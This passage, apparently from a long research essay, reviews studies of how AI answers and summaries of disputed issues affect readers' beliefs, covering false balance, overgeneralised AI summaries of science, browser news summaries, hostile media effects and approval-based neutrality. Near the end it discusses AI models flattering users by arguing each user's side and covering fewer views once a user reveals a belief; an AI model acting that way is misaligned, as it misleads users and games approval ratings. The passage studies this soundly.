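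More time and outside sources did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions of the same kind. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. The suggestions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

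Neither study used a standard balanced answer. In the first, participants read both arguments and then talked to a model that usually favoured one side, and every question had a correct answer. But a chatbot asked about taxing the wealthy may give no verdict. The first study is more relevant to a chatbot that presents both sides and then gives a verdict. Presenting both sides may make readers less likely to accept that verdict, whether or not it is right.

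### Equal space for unequal evidence

Giving two sides equal space when one is much stronger can mislead even readers who have no bias towards either. A reader who knows little about a topic may reasonably assume that a writer who gives two positions a paragraph each thinks they have similar support.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested how readers respond to balanced coverage of the false claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that presented claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or unrelated information. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. They apparently inferred this division from the way the article was organised, and their belief in it appeared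 to account for much of their uncertainty.

A weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers how the evidence divides, may not be enough to correct a false impression of balance. In Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), participants saw exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts overall, even though they had also seen the counts. They were worse at distinguishing issues on which nearly all the experts agreed from issues on which they were split, and less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

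Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found more encouraging results. In their experiments on climate change, falsely balanced reporting lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree, but weight-of-evidence statements reduced this effect. The two results are compatible, because telling readers about a consensus can help but may not fully undo the impression that two equal-looking cases create. It would be safer to avoid creating that impression.

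Suppose the case for a claim should shift a reader's log odds by +2 and the case against should shift them by −0.5. Someone who starts at 50% and weighs both correctly ends at about 82%. If the answer gives each side the same space, a reader who reads all of it but takes equal space to mean equal strength stays at 50%, 32 percentage points below the belief that the evidence supports. If a weight-of-evidence statement closed half of the gap in log odds, this reader would end at about 68%.

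The same layout can also leave a mistaken belief in place. Someone who starts out 30% confident in a claim should be about 66% confident after reading this evidence, and so should change sides. If they take the two cases as equally strong, they stay at 30% and may feel that a balanced source has confirmed that the question is open.

Dividing the space in proportion to the evidence, as OpenAI's Model Spec calls for, would give the stronger case four fifths of the answer. A reader who judged strength by length would then reach 82% after all. But length is a crude signal of strength, because one large, careful study can outweigh a dozen weak ones and take only a sentence to describe, while a popular but poorly supported claim may need a long explanation. Stating the balance of evidence directly is more precise, but it works only if readers trust the source. Readers whose side has less support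 may see the statement as biased.

A single statement about the weight of evidence would not be enough on whether to tax the wealthy more, because people also disagree about what is fair. But the answer includes factual claims, such as that higher taxes raise revenue and that the wealthy may move their money abroad. The answer could include how well supported each claim is and leave the question of fairness to the reader. This might make it look less balanced, since one side's factual claims could have better support than the other's.

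## What readers learn from AI summaries of a dispute

Saying how well supported each claim is would make the taxes answer longer, and many people want something shorter. Web browsers such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge now offer AI summaries of news articles. A short summary helps with balance because people are more likely to finish it, and so to read both sides. In the formula, this raises *a*. But shortening a text can also change what each side claims, and so how strong its arguments appear.

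### What a summary leaves out

Take this invented passage about a wealth tax:

> In a government model, a 1% tax on large fortunes would raise about £4 billion a year if few people moved away. In one region that introduced such a tax, 2% of wealthy residents left within five years, though researchers could not tell how many left because of the tax. A few economists would rather tax land because it can't be moved.

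A chatbot might cut it to two lines:

> Supporters say a wealth tax raises billions for the government.
>
> Opponents say it drives wealthy people out of the country.

The summary gives each side one sentence of ten words, but both sentences claim more than the passage did. It omits the condition that the revenue estimate held only if few people moved away, and the figure of 2%, which showed how few people left. It refers to a country instead of a region and presents the tax as the definite cause of the departures. It also leaves out the economists who prefer a land tax, so the reader doesn't learn that there is a third option.

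Qualifiers, study limits and minority positions are easy to cut from a summary because the remaining sentences still read well. The side with weaker evidence often needs more caveats, so it gains more when they are cut. Suppose the full case for the tax should raise a reader's log odds by 0.8, and the heavily qualified case against it should lower them by 0.3. A reader who starts at 50% should end at 62%. If the two claims sound equally strong without their caveats, the reader stays at 50%, even after remembering the whole summary.

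*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* defines the value of a summary as R × U / C, where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the text, and C is the attention it requires. Shortening a text raises its value at first by reducing C. Below a certain length, the text omits the conditions under which its claims are valid, and U falls sharply.

The formula is a conceptual sketch and doesn't give the minimum length in words. In a dispute, that minimum could differ between the sides, because a claim based on one small study needs more qualification than a well-established one. A summary that gives both sides equal space could therefore give one side enough and the other too little.

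### Overgeneralised summaries of science

AI summaries of research often make broader claims than the originals. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with their sources, which were 200 abstracts (scientists' short summaries of their own papers) and 100 full medical articles.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose and the 26-week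 period.

Across all the models, summaries had about twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the original abstracts did. The next table shows the newer models' results on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion.

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
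| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate as ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly, so the case for recommending it is weak.

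Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human-written ones from NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes medical research for doctors. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions, but the odds were nearly five times as high for AI summaries of the same articles as for the human ones. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

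The rates measure how far summaries depart from their sources, not how often they are false. Some of the changes are small. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats, and a summary changed this to "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence could support the broader claim.

The newer models were tested in March 2025 and have since been replaced, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Later, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reported that AI summaries of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation were rated similarly to experts' summaries. But these ratings were of quality, and a clear, well-organised summary can score highly even if it overgeneralises.

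### News summaries in web browsers

A much larger study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), tested AI summaries of political news. It covered 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, the researchers had the browsers Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise every article.

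A language model then checked each sentence of the summaries against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the model could not verify the other 14.7%. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%. Accuracy was about the same for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. When Xia and colleagues examined 90 summaries closely, they traced most errors to imprecise rewording or added background that was usually true. They estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained invented claims.

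This score covers only what a summary includes. A summary that left out one side's best argument could still score 100%, so the result doesn't show that the browsers kept the qualifiers and minority positions in the articles.

The AI summaries were less slanted than the originals for about 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral summary. Summaries also toned down 35% of negative articles and 56% of angry ones. They reduced fear for 21% of the articles that expressed it, but introduced it for 12% of those that did not.

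The browsers treated the two parties differently. They toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and 23% of articles hostile to Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the articles expressed praise and criticism rather than from political bias in the browsers.

Even so, it could affect what readers see. The sample contained about five articles hostile to Republicans for every favourable one. Many summaries became more neutral, but among those that kept their article's slant, the ratio of hostile to favourable would be about 6.6 to 1.

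The slant ratings also came from a language model. Its ratings matched a human rater's 80% of the time in a check of only 25 articles and their 75 summaries.

Xia and colleagues measured only texts, and they leave open whether the changes affect readers' attitudes. They also point out that emotional tone can convey how urgent or important an event is. Toning it down could therefore weaken one side more than the other, for instance if that side's main argument is that a problem is urgent.

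### Depth of knowledge after an AI answer

People seem to put less work into learning from an AI summary than from a web search. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend (Hedrih, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 2026).

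The ChatGPT users might have found different information, so the second experiment gave all 1,979 participants the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, so that both groups used the same company's service.

People who read AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person. Hedrih does not report the size of these differences.

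Adding links to the sources did not solve the problem. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, in an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four people clicked on any link. Developers therefore can't assume that readers will check the original and find a qualifier the summary left out.

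These experiments measured how much people thought they had learned and what they wrote, not how accurately they could answer questions. Short advice may reflect shallow knowledge or just low effort, since participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Gardening is also not a two-sided dispute, so findings about it may not apply to summaries of one.

An earlier study used a question closer to a dispute. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to use ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and make a recommendation. ChatGPT reduced the students' mental effort, but also the depth of their inquiry.

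### Political knowledge after a chatbot or a search

The UK government's AI Security Institute found no such disadvantage for political facts. The main trial in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) included 1,147 UK residents. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. A randomly chosen 584 used a chatbot, and the other 563 used a search engine. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. The two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

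Researching a topic helped people tell true statements from false ones. It widened the gap in agreement between true and false statements by 0.26 in log odds, compared with topics they had not researched. If agreement with both kinds of statement started at 50%, an effect of this size would bring it to about 53% for true statements and 47% for false ones. The difference between chatbot and search was only 0.02 in log odds.

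That small difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The trial found no sign that chatbot users learned less, though it could not rule out a difference up to half as large as the learning effect.

Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge. One of those listed as false was that some scientists have said lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates. Some researchers have argued this, so a well-informed participant could have lost marks for agreeing.

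After researching a topic, people in the trial also agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The shift was 0.23 in log odds, and it was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. It isn't necessarily a tilt in the sense used earlier, because accurate information on these topics may have favoured progressive positions. The trial measured participants' beliefs but not the balance of what they read, so it can't show whether the shift was a fair response to the evidence or a lopsided one.

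In a separate study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen position. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. However, they also told the persuasive version to use only accurate information.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more or less than people who used Google.

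### Recognising a fact and explaining an issue

Both sets of results can be right because the studies tested different things. Someone can recognise that a statement is true without being able to explain it, connect it to other facts or use it in an argument. The political trials tested recognition, while Melumad and Yun asked people to produce something from what they had read. After reading the taxes answer, a person might correctly agree that some wealthy people move their money abroad without knowing how many do so or how much revenue that would cost, and they would need to know both to weigh the argument.

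The amount of effort also differed. Chatbot users in the UK trial spent an average of 17.9 minutes researching their two topics, only about two minutes less than search users, and they could ask follow-up questions. In Melumad and Yun's second experiment, people could type just one query and got a fixed result. A long conversation may restore some of the effort that a single summary removes. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied changes in people's political knowledge and confidence after conversations with a chatbot. According to its subtitle, engagement and efficacy, a person's sense of being able to understand and influence politics, matter more than explanations.

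Time spent and self-reported effort are both imperfect signs of learning. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. However, *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025 that generally linked the use of language models in education to better achievement. Those students often used the models as part of a course, where a teacher may set tasks that require more than reading an answer.

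### Testing memory for each side

None of these studies tested how well readers remembered each side after a balanced AI summary. The UK participants' overall scores do not show whether they learned equally from both sides or mostly from one.

A suitable experiment would recruit supporters, opponents and undecided people, and ask what they already knew about the issue. Researchers would randomly assign each person to read a long two-sided text, a summary that kept the limits of each claim, or a summary of the same length that replaced those limits with examples. They would also vary which side came first. Half of each group would take a memory test after ten minutes and the other half after a week, because taking an early test could improve a person's score on a later one.

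The test should first ask readers to list every argument they remember from each side, including those they reject and might leave out of an essay. It should then ask them whether particular statements match the text. For the invented passage, one statement might be that 2% of wealthy residents left, and another that the tax drove wealthy people abroad. A reader who accepted the second statement would have remembered the argument but not its limits. Comparing these errors between the sides would show whether readers remembered one side's case in a more exaggerated form than the other's.

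Such a test would need more people than most of the memory studies had. Suppose researchers scored each reader's gap between the two sides in percentage points, and these gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points. They would need about 250 readers for each version of the text to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two versions' average gaps. Checking supporters and opponents separately would require about 250 of each for each version.

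## Whether readers on both sides find an answer fair

Asking readers whether an answer seems fair is quicker than a memory test like this, which needs hundreds of readers and a week's wait. It also brings in human judgement, which developers' automated bias tests leave out. People with strong views often see even-handed news as biased against them, so both sides might complain about the taxes answer, but studies of AI answers have had more encouraging results.

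### The hostile media effect

In 1982, shortly after Israeli forces moved into west Beirut, militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in the city. Within six weeks, Vallone, Ross and Lepper had recruited 144 Stanford students to watch 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it (*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, 1985). Of these students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings.

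| Average answer after watching | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) to 9 (biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

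Each side thought that the same programmes favoured the other. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Vallone and colleagues argued that the same bias can produce both this effect and biased assimilation, although the two seem to contradict each other. Someone who has accepted the agreeable evidence and found fault with the rest will believe that the evidence as a whole favours their side. Suppose a supporter of a wealth tax thinks the evidence as a whole adds up to +1 in log odds, and an opponent thinks it adds up to −1. An answer whose arguments sum to zero will then look slanted to both, even if they agree about what it contains.

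The students also disagreed about what the programmes contained, giving different estimates of the percentages of favourable and unfavourable references. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for this disagreement, the two sides still differed over bias, so both mechanisms seem to contribute. The researchers suggested that people may notice or remember attacks on their own side more, perhaps because the attacks annoy them. That would be the opposite of the text-belief consistency effect. But the students estimated percentages and did not list what they remembered, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

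The researchers had no independent measure of how balanced the coverage was. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli group, although the better-informed neutrals' answers fell about midway between the two sides. Some of the perceived bias could therefore have been real, but the two sides could not both be right about its direction.

People seem more likely to see bias against their side when they feel strongly about the issue. In earlier pilot studies of articles about the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few participants cared much about either candidate. Among the students who watched the Beirut coverage, those on each side who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side.

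A 2015 review by Perloff reports that many later studies found the hostile media effect on other topics. Hansen and Kim combined 34 studies in 2011 and found an average correlation of 0.296, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.367. In *The Hostile Media Effect* (2020), Krismer criticised their statistics and their mixing of experiments with surveys about news in general. Krismer's own analysis combined 46 results from 23 studies in which both sides judged a specific item. The average gap between the two sides' ratings was 0.67 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93.

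The two estimates are close, since a correlation of 0.296 corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations between groups of equal size. With a gap of 0.67, a random person from one side would see the report as kinder to the other side than a random person from that other side would about 68% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect is therefore substantial, but many individuals don't show it.

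### Maximum equal approval

If the effect carries over to chatbots, a fair answer about taxes should disappoint both supporters and opponents. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Jonathan Stray, David Zhai Yang and colleagues tested how much approval an answer can win from both groups. They also proposed a definition of neutrality based on that approval, which they call maximum equal approval.

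For a prompt x and a response y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing groups give the response, each from 0 to 1. A response is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other possible response would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral response, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the groups:

y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

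The frontier is needed because a bad answer can easily have a small gap. A refusal that gets 0.3 from each group has no gap. But if another response gets 0.69 from one group and 0.68 from the other, the refusal is off the frontier and can't be the neutral response. Nobody can test every possible response, so researchers apply the rule to those they have tested.

Stray and colleagues justify their definition by comparing a widely used AI model to a mediator, who must be neutral to keep the trust of both parties. They think the model needs the same kind of trust. Their equal-approval rule gives each group the same weight whatever its size, so a side with a tenth of the population would have to be as satisfied as the other nine tenths, though they also allow for versions that weight groups by size. OpenAI's Model Spec instead calls for attention to views in proportion to their acceptance and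 evidence.

Approval is a riskier standard when the evidence is lopsided. People who believe that vaccines cause autism might well prefer an article that gives their claim half the space, so judging answers by their approval could reward false balance. Stray and colleagues limited their study to policy questions that depend on values. They expect that people would object to misleading arguments from the other side and that these objections would make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this.

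### How people rated balanced answers

The study covered 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions, some neutral and some politically or emotionally charged, from Reddit posts. Models from five companies answered every question in their default style. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers to each question, one for each side and one balanced. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs, the same layout as OpenAI's answer on taxes. This produced 1,600 responses.

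The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each considered four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one randomly chosen response without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". They gave 208,152 ratings in total. The table shows average approval across all 20 issues and how often the tested responses of each type met the definition of neutrality.

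| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Issues on which it was the neutral response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative side only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
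| Liberal side only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Liberals and conservatives approved of the balanced response almost equally, differing by less than 5% on average. Grok's default response had an equally small average gap, but both sides liked it less than the balanced response, so it was rarely on the frontier. Liberals approved of the other four defaults more than conservatives did, and GPT's had the widest gap. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers conservatives approved of most of the defaults more than liberals did.

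Each side approved of the balanced response only slightly less than one that argued only its own case, rating it about 0.06 lower (about 8%). The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

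These results don't refute the hostile media effect. Two groups that felt equally wronged would also give equal approval ratings, and a score of 0.68 is a little below "agree" on the rating scale. But only 4% of people who read a balanced response gave it very low ratings overall, compared with 14% for one-sided responses. Many participants may have had milder views than the students in the Beirut experiment, some of whom the researchers recruited through pro-Israeli and pro-Arab associations. Each participant could also find a paragraph making their own side's case, which a news report may not contain.

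Fairness ratings changed even less than approval did. On average, readers' agreement that a response was fair was at most 2% lower when it was balanced than when it argued only their side. People apparently find an answer fair even when it argues only for what they already believe. A high rating from one side is therefore poor evidence of balance, and a developer needs readers on both sides to rate the same text.

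The averages are more reliable than the results for single issues. About 186 people rated each type of response on each issue, or roughly 90 per side if the sides were equal in size, so chance could easily decide which of two similar responses had the smaller gap.

Participants stated their position before they read the response, then only rated and commented on it. The study therefore shows how much they approved of the response, but can't show whether they understood the other side's case or changed their minds. Someone who skimmed the opposing paragraph could give the response the same rating as someone who read that paragraph closely.

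### Perceived slant

Researchers can also ask readers which party an answer favours. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 with 24 models and 30 political topics. In their study, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

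Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, both saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. If each side simply saw bias against itself, Democrats should have reported a lean to the right.

However, Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Researchers call this a relative hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on the direction of a bias but the side it works against sees more of it. Krismer found no significant difference in size between this effect and the original kind. A developer can therefore learn something from the direction both parties report, but should be more careful about using one party's ratings to judge the size of a slant.

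When Westwood and colleagues told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. These answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some also gave strong arguments for both sides, as a Google model did on the death penalty. But if the words alone make an answer seem neutral, a developer could improve its model's score by adding vague qualifications. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages these on questions with a clear answer. Hall told Harrison that the answers users think are neutral may not be the factually correct ones.

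### How many views an answer represents

Many disputes have more than two sides. Someone may want higher taxes on inherited wealth but not on income, and an answer that gave only the case for and against higher taxes would leave that view out. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of people's views an answer represents. They named their measure after the Overton window, the range of views that public debate treats as reasonable.

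If W(x) is the set of reasonable views on question x, the coverage of a model's answer is

coverage = number of views in W(x) that the answer represents / number of views in W(x)

The OvertonScore is the average coverage across questions. To find the views, the researchers had 1,208 Americans write short opinions and vote on one another's, then grouped people who voted alike. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. A view counted as represented in an answer if its group rated the answer at least 4 on average.

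The question on gun control divided participants into six groups. An answer that represented only the group that wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed group (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it, which would raise this answer's score to 0.66. The first version counts rare and common views equally, so leaving out a rare view lowers the score much less under the second.

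Across 60 questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. On the weighted version, all but one model scored below a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The answers may still have included the most popular view. A reader whose view gets one paragraph out of two may feel only partly represented and give a 3, which would count against a balanced answer.

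Seven of the models and 15 of the questions also appeared in Westwood and colleagues' study. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to have lower OvertonScores, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out minority views. The two measures differ in principle, but seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, since the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5.

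Covering more views also doesn't always improve an answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold or consider defensible. Suppose people hold six views on a tax, and an answer lists eight, four of which match. Its coverage is 67%, but its validity is only 50%. Adding invented positions would leave coverage unchanged and lower validity further. Even valid additions make an answer longer, and readers may not finish it.

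### When readers expect bias

Whether people think a model is fair also affects how much they learn from it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

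Before it began, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no message, and another saw a general caution that AI can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning, along with facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party.

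| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | — |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts and a photo of Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The plausible range for the strongest warning was 16% to 40%. The general caution had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the model was against their side rather than the idea that it could be wrong. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether fell from 34% without a message to 22% after the strongest warning. The model had the same instructions in every condition, and checking its answers for bias would not have predicted the difference.

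People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the model, and they showed little sign of dismissing it or losing interest. In the formula, the warning seems to have lowered w, the weight readers give an argument, more than a, the share they read. As a rough illustration, the warning cut w by 28%.

The effect of a balanced answer would depend on which arguments readers discounted. If they discounted both sides by 28%, their beliefs would not shift. If they discounted only the opposing side, the reader who starts at 70% would add 1.0 for the arguments they agreed with, subtract 0.72 for the opposing ones and end at 76%. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because the model argued for one position throughout.

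A reputation for bias could therefore make even a fair answer less useful. Developers also have good reason to care about approval, because Stray and colleagues found that people who approved of a response also tended to trust the model and want to use it again. Wording may help too. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that AI interventions made readers more receptive to partisan news from the other side.

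A tool that seems unbiased can still affect people's politics. In *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, Stanford researchers tested an AI voter guide, based on nonpartisan data, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Its users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party and a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates. These changes may all be welcome, but ratings of bias don't measure them.

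### Approval as a third kind of target

A developer can set a goal for the text of an answer, such as presenting each side's strongest arguments, and check it by examining the answer alone. A goal for what users understand or believe requires testing them after they read. If the goal is approval from readers on both sides, the developer has to ask readers to rate the answer, because nobody can tell from the text alone how opposing groups will rate it, but doesn't have to test what they understood or believe.

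Readers on both sides can approve of an answer equally, yet later remember only the case for their own side. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of taxing the wealthy both read OpenAI's answer. Each finds their own case fairly put, sees that the model took no side, and gives the answer 0.7, so the gap in approval is zero. A week later, the supporter remembers only that the tax could pay for healthcare, the opponent remembers only that the rich may move their money abroad, and neither can explain why anyone would disagree with them. If their support for the tax started at 70% and 30%, and each case has a strength of 1, it is now at 86% and 14%.

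Conversely, people whose side has weaker factual support may learn this from an answer and still rate it as biased. A developer who judged answers by readers' approval would then reject this one, even though readers on both sides had learned something from it.

Approval ratings can also reward flattery if each user rates an answer written for them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that language models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. In Stray and colleagues' study, people rated responses that argued their own side about 0.75 and balanced ones just under 0.70. A model that gave each user an answer arguing that user's side would therefore score higher with both groups than a balanced model, and the gap between the groups' ratings would still be close to zero. Maximum equal approval prevents this only if both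 groups rate the same response to the same prompt.

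## Measuring and training for what readers come to believe

A developer with a belief target, a goal for what users understand or believe, would have to measure what people think before and after they read an answer, because approval ratings alone don't show this. Researchers already take such measurements in experiments, and some have trained models on how the models' text affects a reader. Both the measurement and the training are much easier when a question has a known answer than when people disagree about what is fair.

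### A test in five steps

To test an answer about a wealth tax, a developer could recruit supporters, opponents and undecided people, and then:

1. Record their beliefs. Each person gives a probability for several factual claims, such as that the tax would raise at least £4 billion a year, and separately says how strongly they favour the tax.
2. Show the response. A randomly chosen group reads it, half of them with the two sides in reverse order. Another group reads about something else, which reveals how much people change their answers just because someone asks them twice.
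3. Test understanding of each side, with the kind of memory test proposed earlier for AI summaries.
4. Record their beliefs again, with the same questions.
5. Compare the results with a standard.

The last and hardest step is choosing a standard to compare readers' beliefs against. For a settled factual claim the standard is the truth, and for an open one the developer could use the average forecast of a panel of specialists. Nobody can supply a standard for whether the tax is fair, so the developer can only check whether readers understood both sides equally well and whether the order of the sides changed their view.

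The developer also has to make the comparison separately for each reader. Suppose a panel of economists gives the revenue claim a 70% chance of being true. One reader moves from 50% to 60%, and another moves from 90% to 85%. Both end up closer to the panel's estimate. But their average has moved from exactly 70% to 72.5%, so a developer who tracked only the average would conclude that the answer had done harm.

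### Belief switch and belief shift

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) carried out most of these steps with 304 people in the United States. Each person judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. For each one, they set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) and 100%, read a short AI message, said which side the message took, and then set the slider again. They could not choose 50%, so everyone had to take a side.

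Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each answer, so that a belief x runs from −50 to 50 and its sign shows which side the person is on. If xᵢ is the belief before the message, xₚ the belief after it, and a the side the AI took (+1 or −1), then

belief switch = 1 if xᵢ and xₚ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (xₚ − xᵢ)

Someone who moves from 30% to 60% after a supportive message has a switch of 1 and a shift of 30. Someone who moves from 70% to 85% has a shift of 15 but no switch, so a study that counted only changes of side would miss the message's effect.

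The messages varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed messages had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics, while the others had one source, one fact and at most one statistic. To vary confidence, the researchers kept the content the same and added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to one version, phrases such as "undoubtedly" to another, and neither to the medium version.

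| Confidence of the message | Average shift towards the AI's side | Share of beliefs that moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Medium | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| High | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

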